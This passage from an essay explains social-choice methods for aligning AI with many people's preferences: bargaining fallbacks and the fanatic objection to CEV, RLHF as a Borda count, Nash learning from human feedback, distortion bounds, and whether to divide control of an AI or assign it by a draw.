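Suppose Dana, Eli and Finn have equal chances in the draw. Dana and Eli both want the AI to pursue G, which is worth 1 to each of them. Finn's first choice is H, which is worth −10 to Dana and −10 to Eli. Having no AI is worth 0 to everybody. The draw is therefore worth (1 + 1 − 10)/3 = −8/3 to Dana and the same to Eli, so they would accept any deal worth more than −8/3 to them, including many that are much worse for them than having no AI.

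Suppose Finn values H at 1 and G at 0, and L, a milder version of H, is worth 0.9 to Finn and −2 each to Dana and Eli. The draw is worth 1/3 to Finn, so Finn will not agree to G, but all three prefer L to the draw. The Nash bargain is a lottery with a 65 per cent chance of L and a 35 per cent chance of G. It is worth 0.59 to Finn and −0.96 to each of the other two. If Finn's first choice had been worth 0 to Dana and Eli, the draw would have been worth 2/3 to each of them, and they would have had no reason to consider L.

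More generally, suppose a share s of the people would do something h times as bad for everyone else as the others' shared aim is good. The others' fallback is worth (1 − s) − sh, which is negative when h is greater than (1 − s)/s. That threshold is 4 if s is one person in five, and 99 if s is one in a hundred.

This objection comes from a debate about Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal for an AI to act on the wishes people would have if they were better informed. His article on the AI alignment website Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, pointed to Bostrom's parliament as a way to reflect how strongly people care. A small group could use its limited influence on what mattered most to it, so animals might be protected even if only a few people strongly objected to hurting them.

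Thomas Cederborg's post *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) showed that this also helps people who strongly want to do harm. Suppose a tiny number of fanatics among billions of people want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. Their delegates would trade a tiny chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. The other delegates would agree, because they expect a draw and the maximum punishment is so much worse. The lesser punishment could be almost unimaginably bad, as long as the AI could think of something far worse.

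The parliament's hidden rule, that the most popular option wins, adds to the danger. The fanatics could never win such a vote. But if nearly all the delegates vote for the lesser punishment because they fear a random draw, that punishment is certain to be chosen.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to the Arbital page in 2023. In his version, 1 per cent of people want to create Hell for everyone else, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If Heaven counts as 1, the draw is worth 0.99 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the other 99 per cent, so they would do slightly better by giving up the entire future. He concluded that this was more than enough reason not to use random dictatorship as the starting point for negotiations.

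### Excluding harmful options

The most direct reply is to remove harmful options, or the people who want them, before bargaining begins. Removing H alone isn't enough in the example, because Finn would then choose L if drawn. Dana and Eli's fallback rises from −8/3 to 0, so on average they still get nothing from the AI. Removing L as well solves the problem, but whoever writes the list of banned options has much of the power that bargaining was supposed to share.

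Soileau's model has a milder restriction, which bars the person drawn from choosing an outcome if another would be equally good for them and better for the other party. This prevents careless harm, but not harm that the person drawn wants.

One commenter on Cederborg's post suggested excluding fanatics. The commenter acknowledged that excluding people makes it harder to agree on an AI's objective and could even lead to war, but thought fanatics were too unpopular for this to matter much. Cederborg replied that the problem would remain, because whoever most wanted to hurt others among those remaining would still get extra influence.

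The commenter also doubted that the problem would matter in practice, because true fanatics are rare and perhaps nobody would still want eternal torture after careful reflection. Future minds might also be capable of as much happiness as suffering. If so, the worst outcome would be only as bad as the best is good, and a group would need at least half the weight in the draw to reduce the value of everyone else's fallback to zero.

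The main point in dispute seems to be how bad an outcome can be compared with the best one. The rarity of harmful aims is good protection only if there is a limit, because otherwise even a tiny group could outweigh everyone else in the draw's expected value. One person in a million would do so by wanting something about a million times as bad as the others' aim is good, and it is hard to be confident that a very capable AI could not produce it.

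### Veto rights

Cederborg proposed a narrow veto. The AI would ignore any preference about a person unless it showed concern for that person's well-being or that person approved of the AI considering it. Finn's wish to hurt Dana and Eli would have no influence, but Finn's other wishes would still count. This would remove the threat without excluding anyone from the negotiations.

The difficulty is deciding which preferences are about someone and which show concern. A wish for harsh prison sentences is partly about prisoners, and some people sincerely believe punishment is good for the soul. Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading of the rule would prevent the disaster in the thought experiment, and considers control over preferences about oneself necessary but far from sufficient. Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) extends the criticism to other proposals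 for taking an AI's goal from the whole population.

A broader veto would let every stakeholder strike out any option. This works well in the compromise profile, where the larger group would strike out B and the smaller group would strike out A, leaving C. But Finn could strike out G while Dana and Eli struck out H and L, leaving no options.

### Choosing a different fallback

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list other possible fallbacks, including doing nothing and an imaginary outcome in which everyone gets the utility of their own worst option. The choice of fallback makes a large difference to Dana, Eli and Finn. The table gives the Nash bargain for each fallback, with one factor per person.

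| Fallback | Bargain | Worth to Dana and Eli | Worth to Finn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 35% G, 65% L | −0.96 | 0.59 |
| Random draw without H | 67% G, 33% L | 0 | 0.30 |
| No AI | 89% G, 11% L | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Everyone's worst utility | 100% L | −2.00 | 0.90 |

Letting the parties set the fallback through their own threats would also be risky. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes a game that John Nash proposed in 1953, in which each player chooses what to do if talks fail, knowing that this choice will affect the final bargain. A player can therefore gain by threatening to hurt the other side badly.

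Having no AI is the best of these fallbacks for Dana and Eli, but it strengthens anyone who is content with the world as it is. It could also block every agreement. If just one stakeholder believes that an AI that fails to punish heretics is worse than no AI, the others can't build one without either punishing heretics or overriding that person. (Powerful groups might also refuse to take part at all, whatever the fallback.)

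A designer could bar the winner of the draw from leaving anyone worse off than if talks failed, a rule de Clippel considers in *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution* (2004). Suppose that failure means having no AI. If drawn, Finn could then choose at most a 1/3 chance of L, with G otherwise. That lottery is worth 0 to Dana and Eli, the same as having no AI. Averaged over who wins the draw, the result is worth 2/3 each to Dana and Eli and 0.1 to Finn, as in the table's "No AI" row. De Clippel proved that, under mild conditions, the Nash bargain gives everyone at least as much as this restricted draw.

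This floor protects only expected utility, so Dana and Eli still face a 1/9 chance of L, which is much worse for them than having no AI. To rule that out, the designer would have to apply the floor to each option instead of to lotteries. Only G would then remain, and Finn would get nothing from the bargain.

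## Training a language model on a randomised rule

A language model draws from a lottery whenever it answers a question. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step its parameters give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). The parameters therefore give each possible answer to a prompt a probability, and these probabilities add up to one.

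Training on people's preferences changes these probabilities. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, point out that such training is a voting rule, which takes in many people's preferences and returns a lottery over answers. A developer who wants a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of B can train the model until it gives A six times in ten. Ordinary sampling then makes a new draw for every answer, so no separate lottery mechanism is needed. The hard part is training the model towards the right lottery, because the standard method has a different target.

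### RLHF as a Borda count

The standard method is RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback. It has three steps:

1. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer.
2. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each answer x a score r(x). The scores should predict people's choices, and the predicted chance that someone chooses x over y is σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). This formula is the Bradley-Terry model.
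3. The developer trains the language model to give answers with high scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as.

The penalty is a weight τ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If training finds the exact optimum, an answer's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's score. A small τ therefore turns small differences in score into large differences in probability.

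The second step assumes that one set of scores is right for everybody and treats disagreement as noise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what happens when the disagreement is real. In an idealised case, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, the scores rank answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time somebody ranks it above another option.

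At the best fit, each answer's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. If the predicted share were too low, raising the answer's score would improve the fit, and if it were too high, lowering the score would. Since the predicted share rises with the score, an answer that wins more often must have a higher score.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example of five people ranking three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. With two points for each first place and one for each second, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. RLHF therefore favours red, although three of the five people put blue first.

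The best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. They predict that 58 per cent of people would choose red over blue, but only 40 per cent do. The prediction is wrong because the model must fit three comparisons with one score per colour, and red's unanimous victory over green raises red's score. If the starting model gives the colours equal chances, a model trained with a penalty weight of τ = 1 produces red 51 per cent of the time, blue 38 per cent and green 11 per cent. With τ = 0.1, it produces red 95 per cent of the time.

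In the cycle profile, a and c tie with 13 points each and b has 10, so small chance differences in training could decide between a and c. In the compromise profile, A gets 120 points, C 100 and B 80. C loses to A, at least if people always choose the answer they prefer, even though the Borda count tends to reward broadly acceptable options.

Some developers first replace people's individual choices between each pair of answers with the majority's choice. This can change the winner, even though it looks like routine data cleaning. According to Halpern and colleagues, it turns the rule into one that ranks answers by how many majority votes they win. In the colour example, blue would then come first.

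Real reward models also fall short of the idealised one because a single set of parameters has to score every answer to every prompt, so improving the fit on one comparison can worsen it on another. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2024 theorem by Luise Ge and others about reward models whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. Even if everyone prefers one answer to another, such a model can give the other one the higher score.

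### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats training as a game between two language models instead of using scores. Both models answer the same prompt, a randomly chosen person picks the answer they prefer, and each model's payoff is the probability that its answer is picked. The aim is to find a model whose lowest win rate against any other model is as high as possible.

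This is the majority game behind maximal lotteries, with language models as the players. Its solution is a model that wins at least half the time against every other model, and that model is a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that this still holds when some people like two answers equally, as long as they choose between them at random.

In the colour example, the solution is to say blue every time. In the cycle profile, it is to give a, b and c with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Nobody can solve the game directly for every answer a language model could write, so developers approximate the solution through self-play, comparing the model's answers with each other and training it to give the winning ones more often.

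Here too, developers in practice penalise both players for moving away from the starting model. The game then has exactly one solution, but it is no longer a maximal lottery. In that solution, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(w/τ), where w is how often the answer would beat one from the trained model.

| Starting chances of red, blue, green | Penalty weight τ | Final chances of red, blue, green |
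|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.02 | 1%, 99%, 1% |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.1 | 31%, 64%, 5% |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.1 | 87%, 13%, 0% |

(The figures are for the five people above, and rounding explains why the first row adds up to 101.)

In the last row, the starting model's bias towards red outweighs a 60 per cent majority for blue. That bias comes from the model's training text, and nobody voted for it. A developer who promises people a maximal lottery therefore has to make the penalty weak enough to prevent this, or choose a starting model that is roughly neutral between the options. But removing the penalty entirely could let the model drift into answers that the comparisons never covered.

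### Three tests with colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using the version not yet trained to follow instructions. The prompt always asked for a favourite colour from red, blue and green. They generated 2,048 comparisons for each dataset, each time picking two colours at random, picking a simulated person, and recording which colour that person ranked higher. They trained one copy of the model with RLHF and another with Self-Play Preference Optimization, a method from the same family as Nash learning. A third copy served as the reward model.

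| Simulated population | RLHF | Self-play method |
|---|---|---|
| Two people rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Nearly always red | Nearly always blue |
| The same people without green | Nearly always blue | Nearly always blue |
| Three people whose majority preferences form a circle | Always green | About a third each |

In the second row, RLHF reverses its choice between red and blue when green, which nobody puts first, is added to the list. In the third row, the three colours are in symmetrical positions, so RLHF's choice of green was due to chance in that training run.

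These results match the theory closely, but they are weak evidence about larger problems, such as those where the answers are paragraphs and people disagree about values. The answers were single words, the prompt never changed, and the simulated people never hesitated or changed their minds. With so few options, one could work out the maximal lottery by hand and program the model to follow it. The experiment still shows that training can make a language model keep three answers in balance, which isn't obvious, since RLHF collapsed onto one of them.

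The researchers also question the comparisons themselves. A person's choice between two sentences may be weak evidence of what they really want, and an answer that suits a comedy show may be wrong at work.

### How much welfare each method can lose

Rankings don't record how much people care, which is why maximal lotteries choose A in the compromise profile. But people sometimes hesitate when comparing answers, and their hesitation can indicate how much they care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses x over y with probability σ(β × (u(x) − u(y))). A higher β means that people choose more consistently.

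In the compromise profile with β = 5, members of the larger group choose A over C only 62 per cent of the time, because A is barely better for them, while members of the smaller group choose C over A 99 per cent of the time. Overall, C wins 62 per cent of its comparisons with A and also beats B, so both RLHF and Nash learning would pick C. Nash learning still picks C until β reaches about 16, and RLHF until about 19.5 if all pairs come up equally often. At higher values, people choose so consistently that their comparisons are nearly as uninformative as rankings.

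This result is encouraging, but it depends on people hesitating between options, and they may not. If everyone in the larger group always chooses A over C, A gets 60 per cent of those choices and wins. The result also depends on everyone having the same β. If β varies, a decisive person's mild preferences would look like strong ones.

Gölz and colleagues measure each method by its distortion, this time as a ratio of average utilities (the best achievable to what the method delivers) instead of distances. They proved that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

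(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when the list of answers is long.

For example, suppose β is 5 and one person in a hundred values some answer a at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other ninety-nine value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.004. The first person nearly always chooses a, and the others choose it slightly less than half the time, so every comparison splits evenly. The data therefore don't distinguish a from the other answers, although its average utility is about 2.5 times as high.

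Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. The chance that a person chooses x over y is at most 1/2 + β(u(x)/4 − ℓu(y)), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. Averaging this bound over people relates win rates to average utilities. The Nash solution wins at least half the time against every other model, including the one with the highest average utility. That model's average utility is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash solution's, which is the same number as in the formula above.

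| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning: distortion at most | RLHF without a penalty: distortion at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The figures for RLHF are upper limits, so its true worst case may be better. Gölz and colleagues proved that when β is large, RLHF's worst case is at least about β, which is twice as bad as Nash learning's.

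RLHF does much worse when training must also stay close to the starting model. Suppose β is 10 and nearly everyone values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, while three people in ten thousand value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b's few supporters make it win slightly more often, about 3.5 times in ten thousand compared with 2.7 for a. If c appears in the comparisons 10,000 times as often as a or b, these rare wins against c determine the scores of a and b, so b scores higher than a.

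This matters when the starting model almost never answers c and the limit on change keeps c rare. The remaining choice is between a and b, and training moves the model towards b, although a has more than 300 times b's average utility. In general, RLHF's distortion under such a limit can grow exponentially with β, and it has no upper bound for some ways the developer could choose the pairs to compare. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee under the limit, but that guarantee only covers how well the model does compared with others that are equally close to the starting model.

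### Reworded answers

Ten thousand near-identical copies of c would have the same effect as comparing c ten thousand times as often. This matters in practice because language models produce many versions of the same answer that differ only in wording, order or length. The number of versions in the comparisons depends on how the developer samples and filters them, and has little to do with what people want.

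In the colour example, all five people rank green immediately below red, so suppose "green" is a slightly worse wording of the red answer. Without green, blue beats red by three to two and RLHF favours blue. Adding green gives red a unanimous win over its own copy, and RLHF switches to red. Someone who wanted red to win could therefore submit slightly worse wordings of the same proposal.

Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy, which gives answers in crowded regions less weight when fitting the scores. The developer measures how similar any two answers are, then weights each answer by the share of the whole space of answers that lies closest to it. Adding a near-copy then has little effect on the scores. However, somebody has to decide what counts as similar, and two constitutions for an AI might differ by one word, such as "may" instead of "must", and mean very different things.

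Maximal lotteries, and so Nash learning without a penalty, handle exact copies well, but near-copies can still make their probabilities jump, however close the copies are. If a majority prefers one of two wordings of an answer, the wordings don't share the answer's probability, as with c1 and c2 in the cycle profile. A few changed votes can then move all of that probability from one wording to the other. This particular jump is harmless if the two wordings mean the same thing.

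### Larger models and real disagreements

Researchers have since tried versions of Nash learning on realistic tasks. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reports runs from 2024 on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In each of three rounds, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, GPT-4o rated them and an answer of its own, and the researchers trained the model on pairs whose ratings were far apart. Llama's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o on the AlpacaEval 2.0 test rose from 31.7 to 45.3 per cent, and Mistral's rose from 6.8 to 18.4 per cent.

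The gains are large, but each comes from a single run, and GPT-4o acted as both teacher and judge. The practical method also drops the parts of the theory that matter most here. In theory, the average of the models from all the rounds approaches the Nash solution, but Tsai and colleagues kept one model from the end. They also used ratings on a single scale, which can't represent a majority circle. The experiment is good evidence that the method improves a chatbot's answers by GPT-4o's standards, but almost no evidence of how it would divide probability between groups of people who disagree.

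Another method leaves the model's parameters unchanged. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) have the model write 64 answers to a prompt. A second model judges which answer is better in each of the 2,016 possible pairs, and the researchers solve the resulting game by linear programming. The solution assigns a probability to each answer, and the final answer is drawn at random using those probabilities. They tested this on 100 prompts from each of three datasets, using another AI model to judge whether the result was better than a reference answer.

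| Dataset | Win rate of the original model | Win rate with the Nash draw |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) | 44.1% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback (following instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% |

The lottery in this approach is an explicit list of probabilities, which other people can inspect before the draw. Win rates don't measure this advantage for a designer who wants a randomised rule. But the method can only choose among answers the original model is likely to write, and any bias in the second model carries over into the result. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

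A Nash solution can also depend on very small majorities. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues call this a fragile consensus in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026). If 51 per cent of people prefer one answer to another, it takes about 9,600 comparisons of that pair to distinguish the majority from an even split with 95 per cent confidence. With fewer, the trained model may always give an answer that most people would vote against. They propose choosing the model with the best worst-case result across all preferences close enough to the data. Judges preferred this model's summaries to those of a standard Nash method in five of six set-ups, and it did about as well as the standard method when the original data were right.

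None of these experiments shows how particular groups fare. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, studied this using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and used other people's ratings to measure the welfare of six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age, gender and expertise. For each group, they divided the welfare the group would get from its best lottery by the welfare it actually got.

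With a single lottery from Nash learning, this ratio averaged 1.28 for the worst-off group, compared with 1.12 for an untrained lottery that gave all four coffees equal chances. Nash learning raised average welfare in the whole population but lowered it for several groups. When the researchers gave different groups different lotteries, the worst ratio fell to 1.08.

They found a similar gap in a second study, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen characters. The worst group's ratio was 1.36 with one lottery and 1.07 with separate lotteries. Here the equal-chance lottery did worst, at 1.74, partly because two of the six answers were false.

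Serving groups separately is attractive for coffee and for many questions people ask a chatbot. It isn't possible when everyone has to live with the same decision, such as how an AI allocates kidneys or what goals a powerful system pursues. The result for a single lottery then applies, and it suggests that even the best guarantee about average welfare leaves minorities unprotected.

### One model that acts like a random dictator

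Random dictatorship gives a minority some influence. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show how to build it into a single model. They study an AI that repeatedly chooses between two options. Each option has a list of numerical features, and a person's utility is a weighted sum of those features, with weights that differ from person to person.

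Suppose an AI chooses which of two patients gets a kidney, and one of the features is how long a patient has waited. If the patients it chooses have waited two months longer on average than a coin toss would have produced, its impact on that feature is 2. The impacts on all the features together form a vector ψ. If θ is the vector of a person's weights, that person's welfare from the AI, compared with a coin toss, is

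θ · ψ,

which means multiplying each impact by the person's weight for it and adding up the results.

Welfare is therefore linear in impact, even though it is a complicated function of the model's parameters. If each person has an ideal AI, drawing one of these at random gives everybody the same expected welfare as an AI whose impact is the weighted average of the ideal AIs' impacts. The developer can calculate that average and look for a single set of parameters that produces it.

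Such parameters exist exactly when the average lies strictly inside the set of achievable impacts. If the people in the draw disagree about every choice, the target never requires the model to pick an option with certainty, and one set of parameters can match it. If they all pick the same option in some choice, random dictatorship always picks it too, but a model of this kind gives every option a probability above zero. The model may therefore only be able to approach the target as its parameters grow without limit.

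The single model gives each person the same expected welfare as the draw, but it may make some choices with different probabilities. A person could lose a little on some choices and gain it back on others.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also found that ordinary training on anonymous comparisons already comes close to this. If questions appear in the same proportions in training and in use, the fitted model has the same impact as picking a random person from those who labelled each question and choosing as that person would. If everyone labels consistently and each person's share of the labels is the same on every question, this is random dictatorship weighted by those shares.

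A company that hires people to compare answers therefore decides how much weight each person has in the lottery, even if unintentionally. Someone who labels twice as many answers as another person has twice the weight, and people the company never hires have none.

Random dictatorship is strategyproof in this setting, as Gibbard's work suggests. But other rules are strategyproof too, including a majority vote on every choice, because utilities are weighted sums and every choice has two options.

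The main weakness is also familiar. Suppose ninety people each gain 1 if the AI chooses x instead of y, and ten people each lose 10. Choosing y is better overall, by 100 to 90. Random dictatorship chooses x nine times in ten, which is worse on average than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that for any fixed weights in the draw, some set of preferences makes random dictatorship deliver as small a fraction of the best achievable welfare as one likes. (The proof assumes that the measure of welfare counts more than one person.)

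This worst case didn't appear in their data. They fitted separate weights for each participant in four datasets, covering kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and answers from language models. Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare in all four. On kidneys and food, people mostly agreed about the direction of their preferences but differed in how strongly they held them. On trolley problems and language models' answers, they also disagreed about the direction.

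The data on language models' answers come from 2,387 people. When the simulated choices were highly consistent, welfare varied less from person to person under random dictatorship than under RLHF or the rule that maximises total welfare. But under all three, some people did worse than they would have with a coin toss.

Because welfare is linear in impact, a developer can require a minimum level of welfare for each person and still solve the problem by standard methods. The solution in effect gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. These minimums removed the harm but lowered average welfare, and most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people.

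One possible minimum is the welfare each person would get from random dictatorship. The result is the AI that produces the highest total welfare while leaving nobody worse off than they would be under the draw. This achieves much of what bargaining with a random fallback was supposed to, without any negotiation. But it is just as vulnerable to people whose first choice would hurt everyone else.

These results hold only to the extent that people's values are weighted sums of the features. Wojtowicz and colleagues used just fifteen features to summarise each of a language model's answers, and don't claim that fifteen are enough in practice. If training also changes how the model represents answers, the guarantees become approximate.

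### Why RLHF can look like two different rules

RLHF ranks answers by the Borda count and also behaves like a randomly chosen labeller. These results are compatible because both come from the same equation, in which each answer's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. They differ in what the developer does with the scores.

In the example with five people and three colours, if we repeatedly pick two colours at random and ask a random person to choose between them, red wins 7/15 of the time, blue 6/15 and green 2/15. These are the Borda scores divided by 15. We get exactly the same shares if we instead choose between the two colours using the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for the fitted scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a model that chooses this way. RLHF's third step instead trains a model to seek the highest score, and with a weak penalty that model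 chooses red every time.

The labeller in this comparison sees only two colours. A randomly chosen person picking from all three would choose blue 60 per cent of the time, red 40 per cent and green never. So even a model that perfectly imitates its labellers on pairs of answers may not behave like random dictatorship when choosing from a longer list.

A mixture of reward models can get closer to random dictatorship. Halpern and colleagues describe a method, which four of them published in 2025, that fits a small set of weighted reward models so that the total weight of the models preferring x to y matches the share of people who do. The developer trains one language model on each reward model, then draws one of the language models using the weights as probabilities. In the colour example, a reward model that ranks them red, green, blue with weight 0.4 and one that ranks them blue, red, green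 with weight 0.6 fit the data perfectly. The draw then gives blue 60 per cent of the time, as random dictatorship would.

The method doesn't require data on which group each person belongs to, but different mixtures of groups can fit the same comparisons. Suppose people are evenly split on every pair of the options x, y and z. Half of them might rank the options x, y, z and half z, y, x, so that nobody puts y first. Or half might rank them y, x, z and half z, x, y, so that nobody puts x first. Both populations would produce the same pairwise comparisons, so the developer could draw at random from the wrong set of favourites. Collecting full rankings from at least some people would avoid this.

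### How a developer would notice failure

Collapse onto one answer is the easiest problem to detect. The developer can ask the model the same question several hundred times and compare the answer frequencies with the lottery the rule should produce. The developer has to work out that lottery first, because a maximal lottery always gives the same answer when there is a Condorcet winner. In the cycle profile, c should have a probability of 1/2, so a model that answers c every time has failed. If retraining from a different random start produces a model that always gives a different answer, the original choice was probably an accident.

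To check whether paraphrases affect the result, the developer can add several rewordings of one answer to the comparisons, retrain the model, and sum the probabilities of all versions of that answer. The total should stay close to the answer's original probability. The test is worth running with bad rewordings as well as good ones, because a slightly worse copy was enough to make red beat blue.

Harm to a minority is much harder to see. Average win rates and anonymous comparisons both hide it, because an even split between two answers could mean that nobody cares or that two groups care intensely. The developer needs some data linked to individuals. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the types of people in a population under fairly mild assumptions, but one is never enough. Ratings on a common scale would be simpler if people gave them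 honestly.

With that information, the developer can estimate each person's or group's welfare under the trained model and compare it with their welfare under the starting model and under an equal-chance lottery. In the coffee study, this comparison showed that training had made several groups worse off. The check should use different people from those used in training and cover a long list of groups, because a minority missing from the list would not show up in the results.

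## One draw, many draws, or divided control

Once a rule has produced a 60:40 lottery, the designer still has to decide how to use it. If A and B are the only options in the compromise profile, random dictatorship gives A a 60 per cent chance and B a 40 per cent chance. There are at least four ways to put these numbers into practice:

1. Draw once, and give the AI the winner's objective permanently.
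2. Draw afresh for each decision the AI makes.
3. Let the groups take turns, with the larger group in control for three turns out of every five.
4. Divide the resources, such as computing power or money, so that 60 per cent serve A and 40 per cent serve B.

Under all four, the larger group gets 60 per cent of the decisions, time or resources on average. The four differ in how far the result can stray from that average, which the standard deviation measures.

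| Method | Larger group's expected share | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One draw | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 independent draws of equal weight | 0.60 | 0.015 |
| Turns on a fixed schedule | 0.60 | 0 |
| Division of resources | 0.60 | 0 |

With one draw, the larger group's share is either 1 or 0, so the standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.49. Averaging n independent draws divides this by √n. With 1,000 draws, the larger group's share has about a 95 per cent chance of being between 57 and 63 per cent.

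But 1,000 draws are much riskier if a few decisions matter far more than the others. If one decision carries half the total weight and the other 999 share the rest equally, the standard deviation is about 0.25. The draws also have to be separate. Whether the developer draws a model beforehand or when the question arrives makes no difference for any single question, but one model drawn beforehand would settle all 1,000 questions in the same group's favour.

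Fresh draws can also ruin long projects. If a project needs the larger group to win ten draws in a row, its chance of surviving is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

### When dividing beats drawing

Whether people should prefer divided control to a single draw depends on how much they value getting part of what they want. Suppose each group values getting everything at 1 and getting nothing at 0.

| Value of a share s | Larger group: draw | Larger group: division | Smaller group: draw | Smaller group: division |
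|---|---|---|---|---|
| √s | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| s | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| s² | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Both groups prefer division in the first row because returns diminish, so the first part of a group's share is worth more than the last. They prefer the draw in the last row, where returns increase.

Diminishing returns are common because people can usually satisfy their most important wishes first. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines ecologists who want to preserve wild ecosystems and animal welfarists who want to end the suffering in them. If the two sides compete for control of a powerful AI with equal chances of winning, the contest is worth 50 to each on a scale from 0 to 100. They could instead compromise by removing only 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects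 that larger animals don't depend on. That might be worth about 60 to each.

Tomasik illustrates increasing returns with someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. This person would rather have a half chance of getting all the matter in the reachable universe than get half of it for certain. Tomasik thinks such values are rare. A group would also favour a draw if its project were useless below a certain size, or if it wanted to own more than its rival, because a group with 40 per cent of the resources can never satisfy that wish.

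Many values may be close to the middle row, especially when the resources are vast. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that people in a very rich future would quickly satisfy most of their self-interested wants. Most resources would then go to the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly, such as a preference for creating as many happy lives as possible. People with such preferences care much less whether control is drawn by lot or divided.

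Groups with different kinds of values can sometimes both gain from a better division. In the essay's example, most people want a good society of a familiar kind, while a smaller group wants to maximise total happiness. If the first group gets the Milky Way and the second gets every other reachable galaxy, both get nearly everything they want.

Combining a draw with a division of resources can also benefit both groups. Suppose the larger group values a share s of the resources at √s and the smaller group values it at s². A fair coin could decide whether the smaller group gets 90 per cent of the resources or nothing, with the larger group getting the rest. The expected value is 0.66 for the larger group and 0.405 for the smaller one, so both prefer this to the original draw.

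Dividing resources can still leave the groups without a compromise. Suppose C is again available in the compromise profile, each group controls its own share, and values are proportional to resources. A member of the larger group gets 1 from each unit spent on A and 0.9 from each unit spent on C, so the larger group chooses A. The smaller group chooses B for the same reason. Members of the larger group end up with 0.6 and members of the smaller group with 0.4, although spending everything on C would give everyone 0.9. The groups would need a binding agreement to spend their shares on C, since each does better if only the other group spends on it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* discusses goods like C, which people value no matter who provides them.

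### When decisions cannot be separated

Some decisions cannot be meaningfully split 60:40. For example, if 40 per cent of an AI's copies publish a secret, the information becomes public even if the other 60 per cent withhold it.

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025), Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant study a similar problem, in which one person is unsure which moral theory is right. They find it attractive to divide a charitable budget in proportion to one's confidence in each theory, as some large donors already do. But this method can't settle a choice such as whether to push someone in front of a trolley to save two others.

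Dividing control can also be worse for everyone than any alternative. In one example, ten giraffes are trapped in one mine shaft and twenty canaries in another, and both shafts are about to flood. Bricks can keep the water out of a shaft, but there is time to block only one completely. On one moral view, all the animals count equally, so it is better to save the canaries. On another, canaries count for less, and it is better to save the giraffes. Sharing the bricks between the shafts would kill every animal. Tossing a coin to choose a shaft would save five giraffes and ten canaries on average. Blocking neither would save six giraffes and twelve canaries, which is better than the coin toss on both views.

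Sometimes the shares cancel out. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor who divides her money between a charity that increases the number of births and one that reduces it by the same amount. Spending the money on malaria nets would have been better according to both of the theories she is considering.

A designer therefore needs to consider how the parts will work together before dividing control. If they would conflict, a compromise or a single draw is likely to be better.

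### Voting rules that remember who lost

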